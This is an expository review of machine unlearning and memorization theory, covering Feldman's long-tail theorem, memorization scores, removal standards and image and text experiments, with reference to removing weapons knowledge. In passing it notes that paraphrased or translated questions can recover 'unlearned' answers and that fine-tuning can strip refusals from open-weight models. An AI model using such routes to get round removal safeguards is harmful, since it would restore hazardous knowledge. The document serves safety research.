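# Can dangerous knowledge be unlearned when rare facts must be memorized?

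## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained machine-learning model has learned without retraining the model from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace it to around 2016 and the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which raised the question of what a company should do when personal data it must delete has already shaped a model. Developers and governments later took up the idea for safety, hoping to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that a model trained on data full of rare cases must memorize some of them to reach the best accuracy, which appears to be a problem for this plan.

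A harmless example shows where the two might conflict. Suppose a language model's training text includes ten thousand obituaries of private people, each giving a birthday that is stated nowhere else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls such birthdays arbitrary facts. No pattern links a name to a birthday, so the other 9,999 obituaries don't help a model predict any one of them. A model that has not stored the birthday can only guess, with about one chance in 365 of being right. Each obituary is a *singleton*, a training example that is the only one of its kind in the data. Singletons belong to the *long tail*, the many kinds of example or fact that each appear only a few times in the training data but together make up a large share of it. To answer correctly about everyone's birthday, the model has to store ten thousand separate facts. Suppose one family then asks the developer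 to remove one of those facts from the model.

Losing one date in ten thousand lowers a model's accuracy on questions about these people by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and nothing in the theory forbids that. Any difficulty lies in how the model stores the date. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly find and delete one item in a model, as they could in a database. An edit aimed at one birthday might damage other people's birthdays, or it might stop the model from giving the date without removing it. The developer can't avoid the problem by training a model that never memorizes singletons, because that model would lack the other 9,999 dates too.

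### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. When the model answers a question without looking anything up, the answer comes from the weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction of the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Fine-tuning* trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It costs far less than pretraining, and most unlearning methods are a form of it.

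Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and train further. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and its new owner can run it offline, unobserved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones, which is why much of the interest in unlearning concerns them.

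### Three senses of memorization

Feldman's theorem concerns *label memorization*, where a model gets a training example right only because that example was in its training data. Lawyers and privacy researchers more often use "memorization" to mean *verbatim recitation*, where a model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) follows the usual test for this, which gives the model the first part of a passage and checks whether it continues with the rest. *Closed-book recall*, where a model answers a factual question from its weights alone, with no source text in the prompt, matters most for weapons.

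These do not always occur together. *FictionalQA*, a dataset for studying how models acquire facts, shows that models very often learn a fact without reciting the document that contained it. A model may also recite a software licence because its training data included a thousand copies. Deleting any one copy would change nothing, so no single copy counts as memorized in Feldman's sense. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) links recitation to this kind of duplication and describes a stricter measure that excludes it, *k-eidetic memorization*, which counts a string only if it occurs in at most *k* training examples and some prompt makes the model produce it.

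A model's failure to recite a sequence is weak evidence that the sequence is absent from the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out a general scheme in which an extraction test can lead to a claim that the model memorized a sequence, but never to a finding that the sequence is absent.

Label memorization has an exact score. Write *S* for the training data, *A* for the training procedure, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for example number *i*, an input with its correct answer. Training involves chance, so running *A* twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models *h*. Feldman defines

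$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same data without example *i*. Suppose the task is to sort photographs into ten classes, and one training photograph shows a bird from an angle that no other picture shares. Of a hundred models trained with it, 95 label it correctly. Of a hundred trained without it, ten do, which is what guessing would give. The score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level such as 0.5, so this one qualifies easily. One of the obituary birthdays would score higher still, because guessing a date almost never works. Einstein's birthday would score about zero for any single page that gives it. So would an example that the model gets wrong with or without training on it, and a low score therefore does not show that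 the model knows the answer from elsewhere.

Averaged over a dataset, the score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. If a model gets 100% of its training examples right and 70% of new ones, the average score should be about 0.30. Despite this link, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, argue that memorization is not the same as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of new cases. They argue that the gap is an average, so it cannot identify which examples a model memorized, and that memorizing particular examples can raise accuracy on new data.

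Computing the score directly has the drawback of needing new training runs for every example. Usynin and colleagues describe a shortcut that leaves out many random examples at once and reuses each run, which reduces the total to hundreds or a few thousand runs. For language models, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a closely related measure called counterfactual memorization, which is the average accuracy on a text among models that trained on it minus the average among models that did not. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a recitation test needs only the finished model and the string, whereas measuring counterfactual memorization requires the training data and new training runs. Because of these requirements, researchers probably won't measure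 it on the largest models.

### What counts as removal

The classical definition of unlearning uses two sets of data: the *forget set*, whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set*, on which performance should stay the same. A *retrained reference model* is trained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when the models it produces have the same probability distribution as retrained reference models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make explicit that matching answers on a list of prompts would not be enough.

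The obvious way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain the model without the forget set. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for large models. They also describe schemes that split the data, save intermediate versions of the model and retrain only from a version that had not yet been trained on the forget set. These schemes still guarantee exact unlearning, but only if the developer planned for deletion before training began.

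Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and edits its weights until it is close to the reference. One formal version borrows from *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can change the trained model. It requires that, for every possible outcome,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome after unlearning}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome after retraining}]+\delta,$$

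and the same with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the factor is about 1.105. If retrained models hit on the deleted birthday 0.27% of the time, unlearned ones may do so at most 0.30% of the time. Few methods for language models come with any such proof. Their designers edit the weights and then test the result with questions.

The retrained reference is also the second term of the memorization score, so perfectly unlearning a single example lowers the chance of getting it right by exactly that example's score. Unlearning the obituary removes nearly all of the model's chance of getting the birthday right, but unlearning one page about Einstein has no effect because the retrained model still learns the date from other pages.

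Yoon and colleagues conclude that if the fact survives elsewhere in the retain set, a correctly unlearned model should still answer, and a model that refuses does not match the reference. Many benchmarks ignore this. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any change after which a system no longer exhibits or retains the chosen knowledge. The wider usage fits weapons better, since a developer worried about a pathogen does not care which document the model learned about it from. But it leaves the target less fixed, because someone has to decide how much related text to exclude from a proper reference model's training data.

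In this wider sense, *unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the knowledge chosen for removal. Removal can meet any of three standards.

**The model does not output the fact.** When asked for the birthday, the model refuses or gives a wrong date. A developer can achieve this by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter that blocks certain outputs. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which paraphrasing the question or asking it in another language recovered the answer.

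**The model does not hold the fact.** Nothing in the weights encodes the date, so neither prompting the model nor inspecting its internal activity could recover it. The only strong proof is that the fact never appeared in training. Without that proof, an investigator can only report that searches found nothing.

**The model does not easily regain the knowledge.** *Relearning* is when a model recovers unlearned knowledge through further training, sometimes on data that does not contain that knowledge. *Tamper resistance* measures how much further training this takes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls for removal that survives at least small amounts of fine-tuning, but many unlearned models fail this test.

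A model that regains a fact after further training had not necessarily kept it. Any model will learn a birthday if someone trains it on the obituary, and a person who has the obituary does not need the model. For an isolated fact, training shows that the fact was never removed if the answer returns after training on *unrelated* text, or returns much faster than it would in the retrained reference model. The standard is stricter for a whole technical field, because an attacker could retrain the model on public textbooks and get back an assistant that explains and combines what the books contain. A model might hold none of this material and still learn it quickly because it has a good grounding in neighbouring subjects.

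The standard a developer needs depends on how people access the model. If they use it through the company's own interface, the company can monitor requests and change its filters, so a model that doesn't reveal dangerous knowledge may be good enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove a filter and fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

### Why dangerous knowledge is not simply a rare fact

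Some dangerous knowledge, like the birthday, is an isolated detail that a model could lack without being worse at anything else. Examples are a particular molecular structure or an exact setting for a piece of equipment. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers can sometimes find such details and remove them from the training data.

Much of the remaining dangerous knowledge is ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all high-school chemistry to prevent this would be absurdly broad. Thousands of documents teach the same chemistry, so the model would know the subject without any one of them, and each has a memorization score near zero. Theorems about rare examples are therefore of little use here. This knowledge is hard to remove because answering harmless questions also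 depends on it.

Biologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for the practical skill that people normally acquire by working in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the gap between having information and being able to carry out the work as central to the field from its start, and reports an ongoing dispute over how large that gap is. Several controlled studies found that general-purpose models added little to what people could do with the internet alone, while a later analysis argued that such studies overestimate how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds people back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a more recent trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks.

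Tests suggest that models can learn practical skill from text. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, some of them answerable only by people who have tried the procedure. Every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A model could answer correctly because it memorized an obscure passage or because it worked out the answer from general biology. The score does not show which happened, and the remedy depends on it, because deleting the passage would help only in the first case.

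Barez and colleagues rank these cases by difficulty. The effect of specific training examples is easiest to remove, knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and abilities that arise from combining harmless pieces are hardest, because a model may rebuild them from what remains. The ranking is based more on argument than on measurement, but it fits the distinction between isolated facts, shared science and skill. If the ranking is right, the facts a model must memorize are not the hardest part of dangerous knowledge to remove.

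### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs show what any learning procedure must give up under stated assumptions about the data, but not how well real text fits those assumptions. Measurements of the memorization score test that fit, mostly on models small enough to train hundreds of times. Training with differential privacy limits the memorization of every example at once, so the resulting loss of accuracy is weak evidence of what would happen if only a chosen few were removed.

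Unlearning benchmarks measure performance on the forget set and the retain set after an edit. Most use questions, which mainly test whether the model outputs a fact. Recovery experiments also test whether the fact remains in the weights. If it returns after training on unrelated text, it must have been there all along, but a failed recovery rules out only the attack that someone tried. *Pretraining filtering* removes chosen material from the training data before the model is trained. It produces the closest approximation to a retrained reference model at a realistic scale, although the filter may miss some of the material and remove harmless text. Developers' practices show which safeguards they will rely on in a product, but the fact that nobody has yet misused a model is poor evidence that its safeguards worked.

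## What the theorems on memorization prove

Feldman's theorem quantifies how much accuracy a model loses for each training example it fails to learn. The loss is tiny for one rare fact and becomes large only because a long tail contains so many of them. Whether a developer can remove a few rare facts with little loss of accuracy depends on how the losses add up and on whether the theorem's assumptions hold for those facts.

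### The basic model

Suppose the world contains *N* kinds of item, each with one correct label and its own frequency. A training set is a random sample of *n* items with their labels. The trained model must label new items drawn with the same frequencies. In the obituary example, a kind is a person, the label is that person's birthday, and the frequency is how often people write or ask about that person.

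The training procedure has at most a list of the frequencies that occur, with no indication of which kind has which. Feldman models this by drawing each kind's frequency at random from the list and then rescaling all the frequencies so that they add up to one. The labels come from a separate random process, so a kind's label doesn't indicate how common that kind is.

Let $m_\ell$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly $\ell$ times in the training set and that the model still gets wrong, averaged over the chance involved in training. Feldman proves that for every training procedure and every training set,

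$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\,m_\ell,\qquad \tau_\ell=\frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}.$$

Here *error* is the expected share of new items that the model gets wrong, *opt* is the lowest error that any procedure could reach with the same data, and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind.

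The fraction, $\tau_\ell$, is a weighted average that gives the expected frequency of a kind that appeared $\ell$ times in *n* draws. The term $\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency α appears exactly $\ell$ times, so the average gives more weight to frequencies that make $\ell$ appearances more likely. For singletons, the expected frequency is $\tau_1$.

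The proof follows from this reading. A kind that appeared once in training will, on average, account for a share $\tau_1$ of future items, so a model that mislabels it gets that share wrong. Adding up these errors over all the mislabeled kinds gives the sum in the theorem. In this basic setting, total error equals that sum plus the error on kinds that never appeared in training. The theorem states an inequality only because some procedures also guess badly about those unseen kinds.

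### Why outliers have to be memorized too

A small version of an example in Feldman's paper shows why memorization is needed. Suppose the training set has 1,000 items. Half of all items in the world belong to 500 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million.

The training set will contain about 500 items from the one-in-a-million kinds, nearly all of them singletons. It will also contain about 184 singletons from the one-in-a-thousand kinds, because each of those kinds has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in a thousand draws. Memorizing one of these 184 lets the model answer one future item in a thousand, while memorizing one of the 500 is almost useless. Feldman calls the useful kinds atypical and the useless ones outliers.

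The 184 useful singletons and the 500 outliers look the same in the data, since each appeared once. The formula averages over both groups and gives a $\tau_1$ of about 0.27 in a thousand. A procedure that ignores every singleton loses the answers to about 18% of future items, but to keep the useful ones it has to keep all 684. Given the true frequencies, it could skip only the outliers and lose the answers to about 0.05% of future items.

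This result depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/*n*, which are common enough to come up again and rare enough to have appeared only once. A long tail alone is not enough. Feldman shows that if no kinds have frequencies near 1/*n*, ignoring singletons adds negligible error, however many singletons there are. In the example, removing the 500 more common kinds would leave a training set full of outliers that any model could safely ignore.

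The same argument applies to mislabeled data. If a singleton has the wrong label, the procedure has no other example of that kind to compare it with. It still does best by memorizing the label, even though some labels are wrong, as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other. With many examples of the same kind, the correct labels could outweigh the wrong one.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that existing theory does not separate valid but unusual examples from noise and outliers. Feldman's result follows from this lack of separation in his model. The two kinds of example cannot be told apart by how often they appear, so separating them requires other information.

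The theorem concerns mistakes on training examples, which the memorization score links to memorization. If a model would almost certainly get an example wrong without training on it but gets it right after training, the example's memorization score is close to 1. "Must memorize" therefore applies only to labels that a model cannot predict from other examples, such as the obituary birthdays. Feldman includes among these any labels that follow a rule too hard for any practical computation to find.

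### The Zipf example

Many collections of words and images roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Feldman works out the case of 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or roughly 8,500, are singletons. Failing on one of them adds $\tau_1$, about 0.47/*n*, to the expected error, because a kind that appeared once would on average appear 0.47 times in another sample of the same size. The rarest kind of all would appear only 0.09 times on average.

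Together the 8,500 singletons account for about 8% of future items. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that ignores singletons still guesses one in ten of these items correctly, so its error rises by about 7 percentage points. With two labels, it guesses half of them correctly, so its error rises by 4 points.

Singletons also explain why the best possible model in the ten-label case still gets about 15% of new items wrong. The share of singletons in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen, a classical estimate due to Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. Here that chance is about 17%, and guessing fails on nine-tenths of those items. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the same estimate to derive a lower bound on language models' false answers from the fraction of prompts that appear exactly once in training. So the number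 of singletons measures both how much a model has to memorize and how much it will still not know afterwards.

### The price of forgetting a chosen few

Feldman calculates the cost of failing on all the singletons. A developer who wants to remove dangerous facts needs the cost of failing on a few. That sum is not in the paper, but the formula gives it directly. If a model fails on 100 chosen singletons in the Zipf example, it loses

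$$100\times\frac{0.47}{50{,}000}=0.00094,$$

or about 0.09 percentage points of accuracy. The developer could remove about a thousand singletons before losing a full point.

Forgetting facts that appear more often loses more points. By the same formula, a kind that appeared twice has an expected frequency of about 1.09/*n*, so forgetting 100 of those would lose about 0.22 points. The loss per fact is smaller in larger datasets. With 50 million kinds and as many examples, $\tau_1$ is about 0.40/*n*, and forgetting 100 singletons would lose about 0.00008 points.

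The errors from forgetting each item add up, and in the basic model they occur only on the forgotten items. Getting one birthday wrong does not make another harder to answer. The theorem creates no conflict between memorizing the tail and forgetting a few selected parts of it.

A developer can also use information that is unavailable to the training procedure. The procedure must memorize outliers because it has no way to identify which singletons will matter. Someone who reads a document may not know how often its contents will come up either, but can often judge whether the model should answer questions about it. In the theorem, a correct answer about making a nerve agent counts as a success like any other. If the developer would rather have the model fail on that question, the question should be left out of the score, and forgetting the answer then does not lower the score.

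A rule that limits memorization everywhere increases error much more because it isn't selective in this way. Feldman considers a cap of 0.5 on every example's memorization score in a task with ten labels. With 5,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, the best possible error is 1.8%, and the cap adds 1.5 percentage points. With 25,000 kinds and the same number of examples, the best possible error is 10.7%, and the cap adds 3.1 points. Error increases most for groups with more variety or fewer examples. Differential privacy imposes this sort of cap. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which an image model that could not memorize failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

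### When one example carries others

The sum above assumes that an item from the training set comes up later in exactly the same form. Real inputs rarely repeat exactly, since photographs of a bird differ in their pixels and people ask for the same fact in different words. Feldman therefore extends the model so that each kind is a *subpopulation*, a group of similar inputs that share a label.

This version assumes *coupling*, which means that the model's answer on a training example must resemble its answers on the rest of that example's subpopulation. Feldman measures the resemblance with a number λ. The probability of any given answer may differ by at most 1 − λ between the example and a random member of its subpopulation. Failing on a singleton then adds at least $\lambda_1\tau_1$ to the model's error, where $\lambda_1$ is the value of λ for subpopulations with one training example. The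 model succeeds or fails on the example and its subpopulation together if $\lambda_1$ is 1, while the theorem guarantees no added error if $\lambda_1$ is 0.

Some simple methods have strong coupling. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, so if subpopulations are compact and far apart, one example determines the label for its whole subpopulation. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have very many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. For deep neural networks, the only support is an argument that they resemble these methods.

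Editing a model after training can break the coupling between its answers on training examples and its accuracy on new inputs. Feldman notes that when exact inputs never recur, one could change the answers on exactly those examples with almost no effect on that accuracy. Testing unlearning with the exact wording of the forget set could therefore mislead a developer, because the model could fail every such question and still answer rephrased versions.

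Real removal has to make the model fail across the whole subpopulation, which may include questions the developer wanted it to keep answering. A doctor and a poisoner may both ask which compound causes a certain set of symptoms, and both need the same answer. If only one training document gave that answer, removing it for the poisoner also removes it for the doctor. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens. Its subpopulations depend on which inputs the model represents as similar, and Feldman remarks that these groups need not match any category a person would recognize.

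Labels can also carry information about one another. Pentane, hexane and heptane are liquids whose molecules are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms, and they boil at about 36, 69 and 98 °C. A model trained on the figures for pentane and hexane can make a fair guess about heptane. If the developer deletes hexane from the data before training, that guess gets worse. If the model trains on hexane but gives a wrong answer about it, the guess about heptane is unaffected. The theorem accounts only for the error from the wrong answer. Deleting the example can add more error, because it also removes what the model learned from it about similar examples.

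The same connection can let a model infer a fact that has been removed. A model that had never seen the boiling point of hexane could estimate it to within two degrees by taking the midpoint between those of pentane and heptane, which is 67 °C. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates a distinction that Kalai and Vempala drew in 2024 between arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays, and *systematic* facts, which follow from underlying rules. The calculation that gave 0.09 points is most reliable for arbitrary facts. Deleting systematic facts may harm the model more and be less effective at removing the knowledge.

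### How much of an example the model must store

A label can be as short as a date. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) show in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for some tasks, a highly accurate model must also memorize nearly everything else in the example, including irrelevant details.

One task in the theorems is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each kind of example has its own reference string of *d* random bits. A training example is the start of one string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The model has to predict the next bit of a new example. When the training data contains only one example of a kind, the model may later be tested on any position in it, so the model needs to store nearly all of its bits. This includes the wrong bits, because the model can't tell from a single example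 which ones are wrong.

If noise flips one bit in ten, the pattern of flips contains about 0.47 bits of information per position. When the strings are long, a model close to the best possible accuracy must contain almost all of that information about its singletons, even though none of it helps prediction.

The general result uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X* be the training set, *M* the trained model and *P* the full set of rules and frequencies that generated the data. Brown and colleagues prove that for some natural tasks, any procedure whose error is within a small constant of the optimum satisfies

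$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd).$$

The left side is the amount of information about the training set that someone who already knows *P* could get from the model. That person can't learn anything new from it about the world in general, so the left side counts only information specific to this sample. The right side means at least a fixed fraction of *nd*, the approximate number of bits in the whole training set. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model.

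Memorization is again necessary because the training procedure doesn't have *P*. A procedure that had *P* could produce a good model without the training data, and for some of these tasks that model would be exponentially smaller. Brown and colleagues also describe a case in which a near-optimal model must store whole examples from kinds so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again.

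Their proofs assume that the kinds are independent, so one reference string gives no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images. They believe a weaker result would hold without it if examples mix useful and useless detail and the procedure can't tell them apart. Real sentences share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, so a language model might need to store a much smaller fraction of each document. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) surveys this work and cites later results on a different class of problems as a reason not to overgeneralize the claim that memorization is necessary.

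The theorem also doesn't prove that anyone could extract the information, since a model may encode an example in a form that no practical attack can decode. Brown and colleagues recovered over 97% of the bits of singletons from small models trained on artificial data, but they leave efficient recovery in general to future work.

The theorems do not rule out selective forgetting. In the string task, the best strategy handles every kind separately, so a model could lose the bits for 100 strings and do worse only on those 100 kinds. The result does give a reason to distrust tests that check only the label, because a model might no longer give the birthday while its weights still encode other parts of the obituary.

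### How the need falls as data grows

Most of Brown and colleagues' argument depends on singletons, the kinds with only one example in the training data. Their lower bound weakens when every kind has several examples, and disappears as the number of examples grows. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) works out the cases in between.

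They study a smaller problem that arises inside many larger ones. Given *n* examples of one kind, treated as a cluster of points, the model must decide whether a new point belongs to the cluster. Each point has *d* features, and each feature is only weakly related to the cluster's centre. With one example, the model has to combine weak evidence from almost all *d* features, so it must store almost all of them. With more examples, it can average out the noise and store fewer features.

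The proof uses a *strong data processing inequality*, which limits how much information can pass through a noisy step. Suppose that for every bit the model holds about the training examples, it can hold at most a fraction ρ of a bit about a new point from the same cluster. Classifying the new point well requires roughly one bit about that point, so the model must hold roughly 1/ρ bits about the training examples. For a single example, ρ is about 1/*d*, so the model must store about *d* bits. With *n* examples, ρ rises to about *n*/*d*, and the requirement falls to about *d*/*n* bits.

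For *d* = 10,000, going from one example to ten reduces the requirement from about 10,000 bits to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This rate holds for two of the paper's three problems. In one of those two, which uses yes-or-no features, the requirement falls to almost nothing once *n* is well above the square root of *d*. In the third problem, from Brown and colleagues, each additional example divides the requirement by four. Simple algorithms come close to these bounds, so the bounds can't be made much stronger.

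Feldman and colleagues then combine many clusters with different frequencies and show that the requirements add up, with the rarest clusters each contributing the most. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common clusters and about 7,000 training examples. Only about seven clusters will have exactly one example, so a bound that counts only these singletons is weak. But most clusters will have around seven examples, and in the problems where the requirement falls more slowly as examples are added, the model must still store about *d*/7 bits for each cluster, so the need to memorize extends to facts that appear a handful of times.

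Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face problems of this sort, because these models predict the next word from an internal representation in which similar contexts lie close together. This is a reason to expect the same pattern in language models, though the proof covers only idealized clusters.

These theorems concern *excess* memorization, which leaves out everything the model has learned about the cluster itself, so a model that memorizes less doesn't necessarily know less. If a developer adds a hundred more papers about a pathogen to the training data, the model may store less that is specific to any one paper while learning more about the pathogen. Removing one paper's influence would then have as little effect as removing one page about Einstein.

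### When rare facts combine

The loss of 0.09 points was calculated for future questions that each concern one kind, but many useful questions require several facts. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that, in a simple setting, a model can combine rare facts it has seen only once, even if they never appeared together.

Their model works much like a set of shopping receipts. Each receipt lists the items in a basket but gives only the total price, and the task is to predict the totals of new baskets. Bread and milk appear on many receipts, so a trained model can work out their prices. Saffron appears on only one receipt, with bread and milk, and subtracting their prices from the total gives the price of saffron. If vanilla appears once on a different receipt, the trained model can find its price the same way. It can then price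 a basket with both saffron and vanilla, even though no such basket was in the training data.

The proof depends on most receipts containing at most one rare item. If two rare items always appeared together, the model could recover only their combined price. Zhou and colleagues show that when frequencies fall off fast enough, few receipts contain more than one rare item, and the model recovers the correct price for nearly all the rare items that appeared. If the totals contain random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error on a basket with *t* items seen only once grows roughly as *t*σ², up to a logarithmic factor. This result requires frequencies to fall off even faster.

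An item that never appeared gets a value of zero, so forgetting saffron produces the wrong value for every basket that contains it, including combinations nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues do not measure the effect of forgetting, but the Zipf example gives an idea of its size. If 100 of the 8,500 singletons (about 1.2%) were removed, the model would fail about 6% of the questions that each require five different singletons. Such questions may be too rare to affect average accuracy, yet they may be the ones for which people most want a capable model.

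In this setting, a linear model combines facts automatically because it adds up its parts by design. Neural networks are not guaranteed to do this, and in Zhou and colleagues' small experiments the ability depended on how the network was built. When the danger comes from combining facts, the developer has an advantage, because a procedure that needs five rare facts fails if the model lacks any one of them. The exception is when the model can work out the missing fact from neighbouring ones, as with the boiling point of hexane.

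## Measurements of what memorized examples contribute

According to Feldman's theorem, memorization is valuable only if enough of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/*n*. Nobody can check this directly for photographs or sentences, because there is no agreed way to divide real data into kinds. Researchers instead remove memorized examples from the training data, or remove the weights that seem to hold them, and measure what the model then gets wrong.

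### Removing memorized images

Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first direct test of the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller image collections. Each model trained on a random 70% of the images in its collection, so each ImageNet photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from that of about 600. The photograph's memorization score was the difference in how often the two groups labeled it correctly.

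About 32% of the ImageNet photographs scored 0.3 or more. Models trained without them were about 3.4 percentage points less accurate on new images. Removing the same number of photographs at random lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but 0.8 points is small for a removal of this size.

Images with low scores must matter as a group. The random set contained about 32% of the memorized images, so if those supplied all the benefit and their benefits simply added up, removing the set would have lowered accuracy by only about 1.1 points. Ten similar photographs of a bobsled might each score near zero because the model could learn the same thing from the other nine, yet removing images from many such groups still lowers accuracy. Feldman and Zhang's suggestion that most randomly chosen images are easy ones that add nothing therefore can't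 be the whole explanation. The memorized set also included mislabeled photographs, which a model is probably better off without.

For a developer who wants to remove only a little, the loss per image matters more. The memorized set held about 410,000 photographs, so the average loss was less than a thousandth of a point per hundred removed. That average could hide a few images on which particular answers depend, and Feldman and Zhang went looking for them. They defined the influence of training image *i* on test image *j* as

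$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j],$$

which is the memorization score with a test image $x'_j$ in place of the training image. They then counted the pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15.

ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set). For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an influence that large. These are the cases the theory describes, in which memorizing one example lets the model get a later one right. Some are less impressive, since influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken on the same occasion. More than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

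The experiment closest to unlearning used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that belonged to a strong pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so nearly all the damage was on images resembling the removed ones, as the basic model predicts. However, the selection favored this result because it chose training images that clearly affected particular test images.

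Feldman and Zhang also tried to save time by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25 for memorization, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The last layer could label an image it had never trained on because the earlier layers, which had trained on it, represented it much like others of its class. Unlearning an image only in the last layer would therefore have left most of the memorization in place.

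In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks. To avoid training thousands of models, they scored each training example by calculating how the model's confidence in it would change if training gave it slightly less weight. One task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences.

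Zheng and Jiang found that the memorized sentences were measurably unusual. Negative reviews with high memorization scores contained many positive phrases, such as praise for a film's premise before a complaint about its clichés. Removing memorized examples also caused a larger loss on the other two tasks. But all three tasks involve sorting text into a few classes, so we can learn little from them about the facts a model stores.

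### Rare items in new combinations

Average accuracy can also miss the value of rare items that a model needs only in combination. Zhou and colleagues tested their theory of combination on small neural networks. Each training example consisted of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to predict their sum. Low digits were common and high ones rare, with 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights. Every test example contained a nine, usually in a combination that had never appeared in training. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining the results did well, while a network that mixed the images starting in its first layer did much worse.

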